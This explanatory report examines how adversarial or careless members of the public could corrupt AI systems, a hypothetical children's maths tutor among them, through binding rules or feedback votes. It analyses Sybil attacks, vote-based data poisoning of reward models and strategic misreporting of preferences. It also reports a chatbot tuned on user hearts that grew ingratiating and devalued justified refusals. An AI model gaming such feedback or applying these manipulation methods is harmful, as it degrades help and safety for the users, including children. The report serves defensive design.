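# Adversarial and careless correctors when the public can repair an AI system's behaviour

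## How the public could correct an AI system, and what can go wrong

Chatbots, tutoring programs and automated moderators make mistakes that their developers did not foresee, and users are often the first to notice. Usually the developer's staff and paid contractors decide what counts as a mistake and what to do about it. Some designs give part of that work to the public by letting people who see a bad answer submit a correction, which here means any input intended to change how the system later behaves towards other people.

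Early forms of public correction are already in use. On the social network X, a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text) drafts fact-checking notes, and human contributors suggest changes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that these suggestions made the notes more helpful, most of all when they challenged the main claim of the previous draft. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta tuned test versions of its chatbot on the heart emojis that users leave on replies. *Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets members of an online community rewrite a shared bot's instructions without coding. Six communities on the chat platform Discord used it for five days.

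In this report, a corrector is a person or account that submits a fix. An adversarial corrector wants the system to behave worse or to serve the corrector's own ends, while a careless corrector means no harm but submits wrong fixes through haste, error or misunderstanding. A constraint-style fix is a correction that the system must obey wherever it applies, such as a rule forbidding an action. Reward-style feedback is a vote, score or comparison that the developer pools with many others to shift what the model tends to do.

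An imaginary maths-tutoring assistant shows the difference between these. It is free, meant for children of about nine to eleven, and accepts fixes from anyone without asking who they are. A child is working on the problem "Maya has 10 pieces of fruit, and 6 of them are apples. How many are not apples?" The assistant offers the hint "Add the two numbers." A parent looking on sees that the hint is wrong here, although it would be fine for a problem that asks for a total. The parent can write a rule about when the hint applies or press the thumbs-down button.

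### The case for letting anyone contribute

The argument for letting the public correct AI systems starts from the fact that specialists do it now. Developers of autonomous AI systems often rely on constraints, which are rules that specify unsafe behaviours, and specialists write these by hand. Mandel, Best and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Keep It Safe*, object that these specialists are few, have little time, and may not share the general population's values. In *Using the Crowd to Prevent Harmful AI Behavior*, Mandel, Best and colleagues (2020) add that such decisions had historically rested with "a small group of powerful AI companies and developers", and warn that token consultation could give that group even more power while letting it claim that society had taken part.

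Mandel and colleagues' best example is about foresight more than power. Facebook's advertising system kept showing strollers and similar products to a woman whose baby had been stillborn. She asked why the company had not used obvious signs, such as the number of sad reactions to her announcement. Facebook's designers had probably never considered that kind of harm, and Mandel and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every such harm in advance. People who look at real cases can catch some of the harms that designers miss.

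Kuo and colleagues make the same case for individual online communities, which mostly use bots that outsiders built. The outsiders usually leave once the bot works, so nobody who understands the community's norms can adjust it. When a few technically skilled members build the bot instead, they gain power over the others that nobody voted for. On Wikipedia, bots that skilled volunteers wrote to undo vandalism also drove away newcomers. Chatbots raise a similar worry. Lambert (2025) writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular language models. Whether those workers' judgments match what ordinary users want is an open question, and Han and colleagues think that at large scale they often do not.

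These are good reasons to widen the group, but weaker reasons to open it to everyone. Mandel and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and they say that controversial decisions need real stakeholders such as teachers and parents. Kuo and colleagues worked with people who already belonged to the communities in question. Only Meta's system took input from the general public, and it accepted only an emoji. The tutoring assistant goes further than any of these because strangers can give it binding rules.

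### How a rule reaches the system's behaviour

Mandel and colleagues describe the problem with a function C(*s*,*a*), which is true exactly when action *a* does no harm in situation *s*. Nobody has the true function, so correctors build an approximation, usually written Ĉ, and the system may take only actions for which Ĉ(*s*,*a*) is true.

Their test case was Riddle Books, an online game about maths word problems, which is also the imaginary tutor's subject. A situation was the game level plus the diagram a student had drawn so far, and an action was a written hint. With roughly 100 hints and 540 situations, there were about 54,000 pairs to judge. Judging them one at a time is slow, so Mandel and colleagues also let contributors write rules that settle many pairs at once. A contributor sees one hint and uses menus to complete a sentence that begins "The action applies to", choosing all states,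 no states, or states that meet some condition. The interface then shows an example situation that the rule includes and one that it excludes.

To correct the tutoring assistant, the parent selects the hint "Add the two numbers" and restricts it to problems that ask for a total. An acceptance rule then decides whether the correction takes effect. If it does, the software updates Ĉ. The next time a child asks for help, the assistant generates candidate hints, checks each against Ĉ for the child's current problem, and discards those marked false, even if its usual selection method would rank them highest. It then uses that method to choose from the remaining hints.

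Rules for accepting contributions vary widely. Mandel and colleagues discarded the work of anyone whose rule excluded a situation in which the hint was known to be fine. This check works like a gold question, which has a known answer and is used to expose unreliable contributors. They suggest majority voting to combine different people's rules. Kuo and colleagues make deployment depend on some level of agreement within the community. X's fact-checking system uses a bridging algorithm, a scoring method that favours items supported by people who usually disagree.

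For a language model, the developer often puts a rule in the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before a conversation, or in an external memory from which software fetches relevant entries. A rule in a prompt is less strict than a filter that checks every action, because it works only as far as the model follows instructions. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) classes rules in either place as explicit norms, in contrast to implicit norms, which are introduced by changing the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Constitutional AI, a training method, has features of both, because the developer writes principles in ordinary language and training then changes the weights to reflect them.

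We can judge Ĉ by its precision, the share of permitted pairs that are harmless, and its recall, the share of harmless pairs that the system permits. Suppose 20,000 of the tutor's 54,000 pairs are harmless, and the public's rules permit 10,000 pairs, of which 9,000 are harmless. Precision is then 90% and recall is 45%. The rules permit 1,000 harmful hints and withhold 11,000 harmless ones.

Mandel and colleagues put precision first because they would rather block many harmless situations than permit one harmful one. A system can reach very high precision by permitting almost nothing, so they also count how many cases the rules allow. An adversarial corrector who wants to make the tutor useless can do so by getting harmless situations blocked, which lowers recall, a measure that a safety-minded designer watches less closely than precision.

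### How a vote reaches the system's behaviour

The thumbs-down works less directly. Pressing the button logs the conversation, the assistant's reply and the vote. Lambert notes that, depending on the product, the developer may use these records to train later models or only to compare models with each other. In the second case, the parent's vote doesn't directly change any model.

When developers do use votes in training, the classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert divides into three steps. The developer first trains a language model that can follow users' requests. The developer then uses people's preferences between answers to train a reward model, a separate model that scores outputs by predicting which ones people prefer. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

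The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model. If answers *y*₁ and *y*₂ to the same prompt have scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers *y*₁ is

P(*y*₁ over *y*₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. Training finds the scores that best fit the recorded choices. In the last step, the language model is trained to maximise its average score minus a penalty for drifting from the model it started as. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the language model may start producing other kinds of answers.

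Their own method, DPO, needs no separate reward model. For each pair of answers, it raises the probability of the preferred one and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger adjustments for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. DPO still needs pairs, though, and a thumbs-down on a single hint rates only one answer. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a method for such data that needs only a mark of good or bad for each answer. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, named after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses) matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, which makes ordinary thumbs votes practical training data.

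Han and colleagues at Meta tested the reward-model version in a live product. Users put a heart on only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. The team assembled a million examples, raised the share of hearted replies to 10%, and trained a reward model to predict hearts. They then tuned the chatbot on this score and on separate scores for helpfulness and safety. In live tests, the version with the greatest weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell. Optimising strongly for hearts could also make a model repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

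None of that required an attacker. The reward model also learned to give lower scores to some justified refusals, because people rarely put a heart on a refusal. Filtering the training data helped only slightly, so the team kept the adversarial examples in and relied on the safety score to compensate. Han and colleagues do not discuss a further consequence of the heavy resampling. When nearly everyone stays silent, the few who react supply all of the positive examples, and a group that reacts constantly could supply a noticeable share of them.

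A vote is also much vaguer than a rule. The parent's thumbs-down does not record whether the problem was the hint's arithmetic, tone or length, so the model has to learn that from other votes. If the parent turns out to be mistaken, the developer can delete a rule within minutes, but a vote's influence is spread through the weights, and removing it cleanly means retraining the model without that vote. But a single vote seldom decides anything by itself, whereas an accepted rule applies at full strength as soon as it takes effect.

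### Forbidding, permitting and prescribing

The damage a bad rule can do depends on the kind of rule and on what the system does when no rule applies. A forbidding rule removes an option, a permitting rule adds one, and a prescribing rule specifies what the system must do or say. General chatbots mostly allow by default. Mandel and colleagues recommend the opposite for their design. They say Ĉ should be false when nobody has supplied data on a pair.

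| Kind of rule | Where the system allows by default | Where the system denies by default |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidding | Removes an option that was working | Changes nothing, unless it overrides an earlier permission |
| Permitting | Changes nothing, unless it lifts an earlier ban | Opens an option that was closed |
| Prescribing | Replaces the system's own choice | Replaces the system's own choice and opens whatever it dictates |

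The system also needs a policy for conflicting rules. If a ban always overrides a permission, one malicious ban can undo the work of many honest people, but a malicious permission cannot allow what others have banned. If permissions override bans instead, one malicious permission can lift a ban that many honest people support. The designer can choose which failure to risk, and for a children's tutor would usually let bans win.

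Prescribing rules are the most powerful of the three. In terms of C(*s*,*a*), prescribing one action in a situation means permitting it and forbidding every other. If the corrector can also write the text of the action, a child can be shown words that no developer has read. The Riddle Books design prevented this because educators wrote the hints and the crowd only decided where each one applied. A hostile contributor could put a sound hint in the wrong place but could not write a false one.

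### Who the correctors are, and what they can do

In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) present SafetyMix, a test of how well a classifier can learn to tell safe messages from unsafe ones when some of the users who supply and label the messages are unreliable. Helpers label correctly. The standard troll flips labels, 80% of the time in the main experiments, and the "master troll" does the same with messages that are hard to judge. The "lazy troll" adds random errors, so it is in effect a careless corrector. Other types mark everything safe or everything unsafe. The "gaslight troll" submits only unsafe messages, worded to be hard for a classifier to spot, and labels them all safe.

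For the tutoring assistant, the user who marks everything unsafe is like a corrector who bans all hints, and the user who marks everything safe is like one who permits everything. Real users are a mixture. In conversations from the public release of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot from Meta, crowdworkers judged 31% of the human messages to be poor quality. Less than half of those (42%) were rude or inappropriate, and the rest were off topic, nonsensical, incorrect or poor for some other reason. These were chat messages, not corrections, and people who take the trouble to write a rule may behave better, or may have stronger motives to behave badly.

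SafetyMix leaves out correctors who have something to gain. A publisher might want the tutor to recommend its workbook, and a pupil might want full solutions to homework. Such people have reason to submit honest fixes most of the time and a dishonest one only when it benefits them. The benchmark also leaves out the Sybil attack, in which one person uses many accounts to gain the influence of many people. A system that does not check who its correctors are has little defence against this, because it cannot distinguish twenty parents who agree on a rule from one person with twenty accounts.

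What correctors can see and submit limits how they can attack the system. Correctors who vote on answers have little control. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) defines an ordinary user as someone who chooses the prompt and the vote, while the model always writes the answer. Its experiments still succeeded in planting false claims. Correctors who write rules set the condition directly and can often see at once whether it took effect, which makes trial and error much easier.

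In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) use "poisoning" only for attacks on training. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts only the training data, while in model poisoning the attacker also controls the training procedure. Members of the public can attempt only data poisoning, through their votes, because they have no access to the training procedure. A malicious rule in a table or a prompt is not poisoning under this definition, because it involves no training. Most published research on poisoning therefore applies more directly to votes than to rules.

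The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attackers of machine learning systems by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. Slides by Vassilev list four goals: disrupting access to a system, causing incorrect output, extracting private information and getting round the owner's restrictions. Extracting private information is mostly a separate problem, but the other three closely match what a bad correction can do to the tutor.

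Disruption takes the form of over-blocking, which means preventing acceptable behaviour. A troll might forbid all hints on fractions. A cautious teacher might forbid any mention of gambling, which would remove dice and coin problems from every lesson on probability. Children would notice only that the assistant had become less helpful, and nobody would report the missing hints.

An adversarial corrector could get round the assistant's restrictions by submitting a rule that permits something dangerous, such as asking children for their home address. Careless corrections are milder and probably more common. For example, a parent thinking of homework at home might submit a rule that permits full solutions whenever a child asks twice, but the rule would also apply during a graded test.

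Incorrect output is a false reply that someone prescribes for the system, such as the claim that fractions are added by adding the tops and then the bottoms. One person could submit this as a joke and another in good faith, because it is a common mistake among adults. The acceptance rule would receive the same text from both.

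## What theory says about the influence of one bad corrector

The damage from one bad fix depends on how the system combines it with other people's fixes. A developer might average them, put each one to a vote, or make every accepted rule binding. Simple arithmetic gives one contributor's influence in each case, and a few theorems extend the analysis to models that learn from votes.

### Averages, medians and binding rules

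Suppose *n* people each rate a hint on a scale from *a* to *b*, and the developer takes the mean. If one of them replaces an honest score with a dishonest one, the total changes by at most *b* − *a*, so the mean changes by at most (*b* − *a*)/*n*. With 200 ratings from 1 to 5 stars, one person can move the mean by at most 0.02 stars, and ten people together by at most 0.2.

The limit on how far one person can move the mean holds only if the scale has fixed ends and each person gives one score. If people could enter any number, one person could move the mean to any value. Someone who enters 50 of 1,000 scores has 50 times the influence of someone who enters one.

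A median resists bad values better. Its breakdown point, the share of bad values needed to push the result arbitrarily far from the truth, is about one half. With 101 ratings, the median is the 51st in order. If 50 hostile people all give top marks, the median is still an honest person's rating, though it is the highest of them. Ten hostile people would move the median only five places up the list of honest ratings.

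Binding rules don't dilute a bad corrector's influence in this way. If any forbidding rule is enough to block a hint, one bad rule blocks it, however many honest contributors there are. Likewise, if any permitting rule is enough to open an option, one bad rule opens it. More contributors can make things worse, because each new rule is another chance of a mistake. Even without adversaries, if 1% of accepted rules are wrong through carelessness, independently of each other, and 100 rules bear on the same hint, the chance that at least one of them is wrong is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

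One rule can settle many pairs, so about 100 rules that each specify "no states" for one hint would empty the tutor's table of 54,000 pairs if they all took effect.

Majority voting takes this power away from a lone contributor, but only on items that enough honest people vote on. Suppose honest users cast 108,000 votes, spread randomly across the tutor's 54,000 pairs, for an average of two per pair. About 7,300 pairs would get no honest vote and another 14,600 would get exactly one. A person with one account could decide every pair with no honest vote. With two accounts, they could also decide the pairs with one, for a total of 21,900 pairs, or 41% of the table.

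People spread their attention less evenly than chance would, and attackers can look for the neglected items. Common addition problems might collect hundreds of votes while an unusual ratio problem collects none. The developer can require a minimum number of votes before making a change, so that an attacker needs more accounts, but honest fixes to rare problems may then wait for months.

### A panel of five reviewers

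Sending every submission to a small panel avoids the problem of neglected items. Suppose the system picks five reviewers at random from a large pool, and a fix takes effect if at least three approve it. A share *p* of the pool is hostile and approves every bad fix, while everyone else rejects every bad fix. The probability of a bad majority is

10 *p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5 *p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

When 10% of reviewers are hostile, the panel's chance of failing is 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001, or about 0.86%. When 30% are hostile, it is about 16%, which is 19 times as high.

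An attacker who submits 1,000 bad fixes can therefore expect about 9 to pass in the first pool and about 163 in the second. Each fix that passes takes full effect. If submission is free, the attacker doesn't need to know in advance which ones will pass. Even when only 10% of reviewers are hostile, the chance that all 1,000 fail is about 0.02%.

Larger panels help as long as honest reviewers are the clear majority. With eleven reviewers, the failure rate drops to about 0.03% in the better pool and 8% in the worse one. Requiring a five-reviewer panel to be unanimous would cut the failure rate to one in 100,000 in the better pool, but a single hostile reviewer could then veto a good fix, and 41% of panels would contain at least one.

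The weakest assumption is that honest reviewers always spot a bad fix. Suppose 10% of reviewers are hostile and each of the others, through haste, approves one bad fix in five. A randomly chosen reviewer then approves a bad fix 28% of the time, and about 138 of the 1,000 get through. This much carelessness does nearly as much harm as raising the hostile share to 30%. The harm is greater still if reviewers make the same mistakes. If they all share the common misconception about adding fractions, they will approve a rule that teaches it, however large the panel is.

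The other doubtful assumption is that 10% of people hold 10% of accounts. In the table below, 10% of people are still hostile, and every honest person has one account.

| Accounts per hostile person | Hostile share of accounts | Panels with a bad majority | Bad fixes accepted out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.86% | 9 |
| 2 | 18% | 4.5% | 45 |
| 3 | 25% | 10% | 104 |
| 4 | 31% | 17% | 173 |
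| 9 | 50% | 50% | 500 |

A single person can raise the hostile share of a pool by registering many accounts. In a pool of 900 honest and 100 hostile accounts, someone who registers 286 more hostile accounts raises the hostile share from 10% to 30%.

### Why it is hard to limit people to one account

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* proves the standard result on fake accounts. In a network of computers that know each other only through messages, one participant can always pose as several unless a trusted authority vouches for identities. The only exceptions require conditions that no large system could meet.

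If a system tests each new account by requiring a resource, such as computing time, an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can create at least ρ accounts. The system also has to test all accounts at the same moment. Otherwise the attacker can pass the test for one account and reuse the same resources for the next, without limit. A puzzle at a website's sign-up therefore slows an attacker down but doesn't limit the number of accounts.

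Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem either. If a newcomer needs *q* sponsors, an attacker who controls *q* accepted accounts can admit as many more as they like. Douceur notes that if a system can survive a fraction φ of bad accounts, and each bad participant can run *g* accounts, the system can be sure of surviving only a fraction φ/*g* of bad participants.

The theorem leaves a tutoring company a possible defence. The company runs the server, so it could act as the trusted authority, but it would have to check who people are. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* lists trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate the attack, and notes that in practice someone has to do the checks by hand or in person, which can be costly and slow. A tutor that accepts fixes without checking identities has given up this defence, so every calculation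 above that depends on the share of bad people really depends on the share of bad accounts.

### Why a reward model is not an average

When a reward model is fitted to votes, the votes it rated least likely have the most influence. In the Bradley–Terry model, a vote between two answers shifts their scores in proportion to *y* − *p*, where *y* is 1 if the first answer won and 0 if it lost, and *p* is the model's predicted probability that it would win. If the first answer leads by four points, *p* is about 0.982. A vote for the first answer then has a weight of about 0.018, and a vote against it has a weight of about 0.982, roughly 55 times as much. Both careless and hostile people cast such unlikely votes.

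Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by having visitors compare their answers. Removing two of 57,477 votes moved the second-placed model into first place. In those two votes, it had lost to far weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th.

This doesn't mean that two votes can retrain a chatbot. The two leading models must have been almost tied, and a near-tie between two plain averages would be just as easy to upset. The team also searched the finished data for the most influential votes, which an attacker cannot do beforehand, although an attacker can deliberately cast a surprising vote. In other collections, the leader was harder to change. On MT-bench, where expert annotators judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions, the leader changed only after 92 of 3,355 votes were removed.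 Huang and colleagues suggest that the experts and the better questions may explain the difference.

A reward model also has to score answers that nobody has voted on, using features they share with answers that people did vote on. This gives one person a second way to gain influence. A developer may have a million votes but only a dozen that help settle whether hints should mention a workbook. For that feature, the effective *n* is closer to twelve than to a million.

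Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) proved in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that a model trained on pooled votes affects people's welfare, on average, just as if it had answered each question by copying the choice of one of that question's labellers, picked at random. One person's influence on a question is therefore their share of the votes on it. A hostile labeller with 1% of the votes gets their way about 1% of the time, but one with half the votes on a neglected question gets their way half the time.

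The theorem assumes that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features, and that people will ask the deployed system the same mix of questions they voted on. It also assumes that the system keeps some randomness, giving each answer about as often as voters preferred it. Many systems instead favour the highest-scoring answer. A small change in the scores may then have no effect, or it may switch the system from one answer to another.

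It is harder to say how many votes an attacker needs to steer the system to one chosen behaviour. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the number of comparisons an attacker must add. For both RLHF and DPO, the bounds depend on how much honest data already exists. The results suggest that the further the attacker's target is from the original model's behaviour, the more strongly DPO stays near the original compared with RLHF. However, the paper assumes an attacker with unusual powers, including full knowledge of the task and the ability to write pairs of answers that differ in any way the attack requires. Someone pressing thumbs-down on a maths hint has neither, so the bounds are more useful for comparing training methods than for predicting what a member of the public could do. Later experiments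 directly measured attacks made through votes.

### What one strategic voter can gain

A corrector may misstate their preferences if they gain from it. A method for combining many people's preferences is strategyproof if nobody can get a better result for themselves by lying. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, showed that two existing methods are not strategyproof, and that a single liar can ruin almost all the benefit of one of them.

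In the tutor's terms, their worst case could involve 101 people rating hints. A hundred of them mildly prefer a clear hint to one that advertises a workbook. The other person publishes the workbook and gains slightly from the advertisement. The advertising hint also contains a cartoon, which nobody cares about. If the publisher votes honestly, the clear hint wins, so the publisher pretends to care only about cartoons, as strongly as the system can record.

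If each honest person has a preference of strength 1 and the system accepts strengths up to 100, suitable numbers for the hints' features can give the clear hint a total score of about 99.0 and the advertising hint 99.5. The system then shows the advertisement, although it was really worth only 0.1 to the group and the clear hint was worth 99.0.

People who only vote can overstate their preferences too, because the fitted model estimates the strength of a preference from how consistently someone votes for it. Someone with a mild preference picks the hint they like better perhaps 73% of the time, while someone who picks cartoons every time appears to have a very strong preference for them. Overstating changes the outcome only because the honest majority's preferences are weak and the system lets one person claim a preference a hundred times as strong. If the developer capped everyone at strength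 1, the clear hint would win by about 99 to 1. Kleine Buening and colleagues also gave the method unlimited data from each person, so the failure comes from how it combines preferences, and more data would not fix it.

Without further assumptions, making a method fully strategyproof, so that no labeller can gain by lying, can greatly reduce its benefit. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with *k* labellers, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/*k* of the best possible average benefit. For the 101 people rating hints, that is less than 1%. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about elections. Under this theorem, when there are three or more possible winners, a voting rule that nobody can manipulate must let one voter decide everything. The version for rules that involve chance allows only lotteries between such dictators and rules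 that choose from two fixed options.

Their own method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, gives better results but leaves labellers a small incentive to lie. It first estimates each labeller's preferences separately, as a list of weights on features, with a margin of error around each estimate. It then takes the median weight for each feature and chooses the behaviour that does best when the true weights are the least favourable ones within those margins. In the workbook example, the median weight on cartoons stays at zero whatever the publisher claims.

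Two bounds describe how well the method works. If each person labels *n* comparisons and the model has *d* features, then up to constants and logarithms the most anyone can gain by lying is

κ √(*d*/*n*),

where κ is larger when that person's comparisons cover the possible behaviours poorly. The shortfall from the best possible average benefit is at most about

√(*d*/*k*) + κ\* *k* √(*d*/*n*),

where κ\* measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best behaviour. More labellers shrink the first term but enlarge the second unless each of them also labels more. With 10 features and 100 labellers, keeping *k* √(*d*/*n*) down to 1 takes about 100,000 comparisons from each person.

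No anonymous visitor will supply that much data. The method must also know which votes came from the same person. Because it takes the median over accounts, anyone with enough fake accounts would control the result. Its guarantees assume that preferences are a weighted sum of known features, and that the system can adjust each feature's average independently of the others. But real hints combine features, so if the only hint with a cartoon is also the only one with an advertisement, the system can't supply one without the other.

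*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) connects the incentive to lie with the way ordinary reward models average over unobserved differences between people. The result resembles a Borda count, an election in which an option earns a point for every rival a voter ranks below it. Voters can help their favourite by ranking its strongest rival last. Wojtowicz and colleagues concluded, however, that under their assumptions ordinary RLHF becomes strategyproof when each person always votes the same way on a given comparison. The two results are compatible because a Borda count picks the single option with the highest total, so exaggeration can change the winner. In the model of Wojtowicz and colleagues, a vote shows only which side a person prefers, and the system follows each side in proportion to its share.

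Strategyproofness removes the incentive to lie about one's preferences, but it doesn't protect against malicious preferences. A troll who truly wants children to get wrong answers can vote for wrong answers without lying, and a strategyproof method will count that preference like any other.

### How much bad data learning can survive

The tutor could also learn from examples in which people mark whether a hint suits a problem. The question then is what share of bad examples a learner can tolerate. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of error. In benign noise, every label has the same chance of being flipped, much like the slips of a careless corrector. In adversarial noise, an attacker decides what the bad examples look like.

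For the adversarial case, Kearns and Li proved in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* that a learner can keep its error rate below ε only if the share of malicious examples is below ε/(1 + ε). This limit is about 9.1% for 90% accuracy and just under 1% for 99% accuracy.

The tutor can illustrate the idea behind the proof. Suppose a hint suits ordinary "how many altogether" problems and one rare type of problem, and the tutor has to learn whether the rare type is A or B. A share ε of honest people's examples are of the rare type. Whichever type is right, attackers submit examples of the other one. If attackers supply a share β of all examples, the tutor sees the right type at a rate of (1 − β)ε and the wrong type at a rate of β. When β = ε/(1 + ε), these rates are equal and the examples look the same whether the answer is A or B. The tutor can then only guess, and a wrong guess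 means misjudging a share ε of the cases. The full proof uses the same argument for examples of problems that the hint doesn't suit.

No learner can beat this limit, however much data or computing power it has, and even getting close to it takes many examples. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* showed that the number needed grows at least in proportion to ε/Δ² + *d*/Δ, where Δ is the distance between the actual noise and the limit and *d* measures the complexity of what the system has to learn. Halving the distance quadruples the first term. Kearns and Li found that if the fraction of malicious examples is below ε/4, a learner with enough data can succeed by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples, although finding that rule may take an impractical amount of computing.

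These are worst cases, in which the attacker knows the right answer, how common each kind of problem is and what the learner has concluded so far. Random mistakes are much easier to tolerate. For some classes of rules, a learner that gets both suitable and unsuitable examples can cope with any rate of random label flips below one half. Real carelessness falls between random mistakes and the worst case, because people tend to share misconceptions, and these don't average out.

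A public reporting tool may collect only complaints, leaving no record of which hints were fine. Kearns and Li showed that learning from one kind of example tolerates a far smaller share of malicious examples than learning from both. When the right rule is a combination of conditions chosen from *n* yes-or-no properties, the tolerable share is below ε/(*n* − 1), where ε is the allowed error rate. With 20 properties and a target of 90% accuracy, that limit is about one malicious report in 190.

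All of this assumes that the learner trains only after the data have arrived. A public tutor would more likely update continuously, which would let attackers see the effect of one contribution before making the next. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) studies this situation. At each step there is a fixed chance that the new data point comes from an attacker, who can see everything the learner has done so far. The only restriction is that the bad point must lie within set limits, for example because the system rejects outliers. The paper derives certificates, which are guaranteed upper limits on the attacker's long-run average damage.

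The simplest case is a running average that moves a fraction η of the way towards each new value. One bad value at distance *r* from the truth moves the estimate by η*r*, however much data the system has already gathered. With η at 1%, about 37% of that shift is left after 100 more updates. An attacker who supplies 5% of the values, always at distance *r* on the same side, keeps the average 0.05*r* from the truth indefinitely.

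Bose and colleagues could compute certificates only for estimating averages and for linear classifiers, which decide by adding up weighted features. On image-sorting tasks with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned, every attack they tried did less damage than the certified maximum. They also tested a simple linear reward model on HelpSteer, a public dataset of helpfulness ratings, and found that badly chosen training settings left it open to attack. Nobody can yet use this method to compute a certificate for a full language model. The method also assumes a fixed share of bad data, which is optimistic for an open website, where an attacker can send more at any time.

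### Do forbidding rules only remove options?

A designer might still argue that rules forbidding hints are safe. One bad ban may take effect at full strength, but it can only remove hints. If every hint in the library is harmless, the remaining hints are too, so the worst outcome is a less useful tutor.

The argument is sound if every option left after the ban is acceptable in that situation, and if doing nothing is also acceptable, in case the ban leaves no options. A library of educator-written hints for fraction problems nearly meets both conditions.

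Hostile bans can make a system worse if it already permits some bad options, even though bans add no new ones. In the earlier example, the rules permit 10,000 pairs of hints and situations, of which 9,000 are harmless. If hostile bans remove 5,000 of the harmless pairs, 4,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful ones remain, and precision falls from 90% to 80%. A tutor that picks at random among the permitted pairs is then twice as likely to give a child a harmful hint. A tutor that ranks its hints can also get worse if a ban removes a good first choice and the next choice is bad.

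In other situations, saying nothing is harmful. Suppose a child tells the tutor that someone at home is hurting them. The tutor would normally urge the child to tell an adult they trust, but a rule against discussing family matters would make it change the subject. Such a rule sounds sensible and might come from a well-meaning parent. A ban on contradicting the pupil would do similar but milder harm, because the tutor would leave wrong answers uncorrected. For an assistant that gives medical or safety advice, removing a warning can be as dangerous as adding a false statement.

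Enough bans also work like a prescribing rule. If the tutor has four hints for a problem, banning three leaves only the fourth. The publisher in the workbook example could get the advertisement shown by banning the alternatives, without submitting a rule that mentions it. A reviewer who looked at each ban separately might find nothing wrong.

Finally, bans can conflict with what the system has to do. Wojtowicz and colleagues studied constraints that a designer chooses, such as a minimum level of benefit for every person affected. Tightening these constraints never improves the best achievable average, and constraints that are too tight leave no solution. Public bans have the same property, since the best option in a smaller set can't be better than the best in a larger one. A system with no permitted actions left might refuse, fall back on a default reply or ignore some of its rules. Whether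 the bans are harmless then depends on which of these the developer chose, and the correctors may never have seen that choice.

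## Experiments with honest crowds who write rules for AI systems

The panel calculations assumed that honest reviewers usually recognise a bad fix. Researchers have run only a few experiments in which ordinary people set limits on an AI system, and honest participants made many mistakes. In the experiments closest to the imaginary tutor, Mandel and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers to decide where each hint in the maths game Riddle Books could safely appear. Nearly three-quarters of the permissions workers gave in the simplest version of the task were wrong.

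### How far ahead people look

A rule about a single action works well only if its author also considered the action's later effects. For example, a true hint may lead a child towards a diagram from which no other hint can help. Mandel and colleagues built a small game, CarefulCar, to test whether people take such delayed harm into account. Players steered a driverless car through a grid of roads. Roadblocks destroyed the car, one-way roads carried it along with no chance to turn, and ice patches spun it in a random direction. After three practice levels, 299 workers judged whether a particular move was safe in each of eight situations.

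Between 40% and 45% of the players in each group gave exactly the answers expected from someone who counts all future harm. At most 5% answered like someone who looks only as far as the next choice, and none answered like someone who counts only an immediate crash. What the players had at stake made little difference to their answers. In one group, mistakes reduced the player's own bonus. Players in another group believed that mistakes would reduce the next worker's bonus, and those in the third risked only the imaginary car.

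The distance to a trap mattered more. No more than 6% of any group approved a move that led to a square where every exit hit a roadblock. When the same trap was one decision further away, between 40% and 51% approved. If 42% of reviewers make such a mistake independently, a majority of a five-person panel will make it about 35% of the time. The players could also see the whole map, whereas a parent correcting the tutor sees one hint and has to imagine the rest of the lesson.

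Between 54% and 62% of players said that a move with a 1.2% risk of a crash was unsafe. That caution may be right for a car, but reviewers who treated hints the same way would block many useful ones.

### Judging hints one at a time

Educators had written each Riddle Books hint for one diagram on which children were stuck. The game's developers first tried showing each hint only for that diagram. Mandel and colleagues report that this worked poorly, probably because the game had too few hints to choose from. The crowd's job was to find other situations in which each hint would do no harm.

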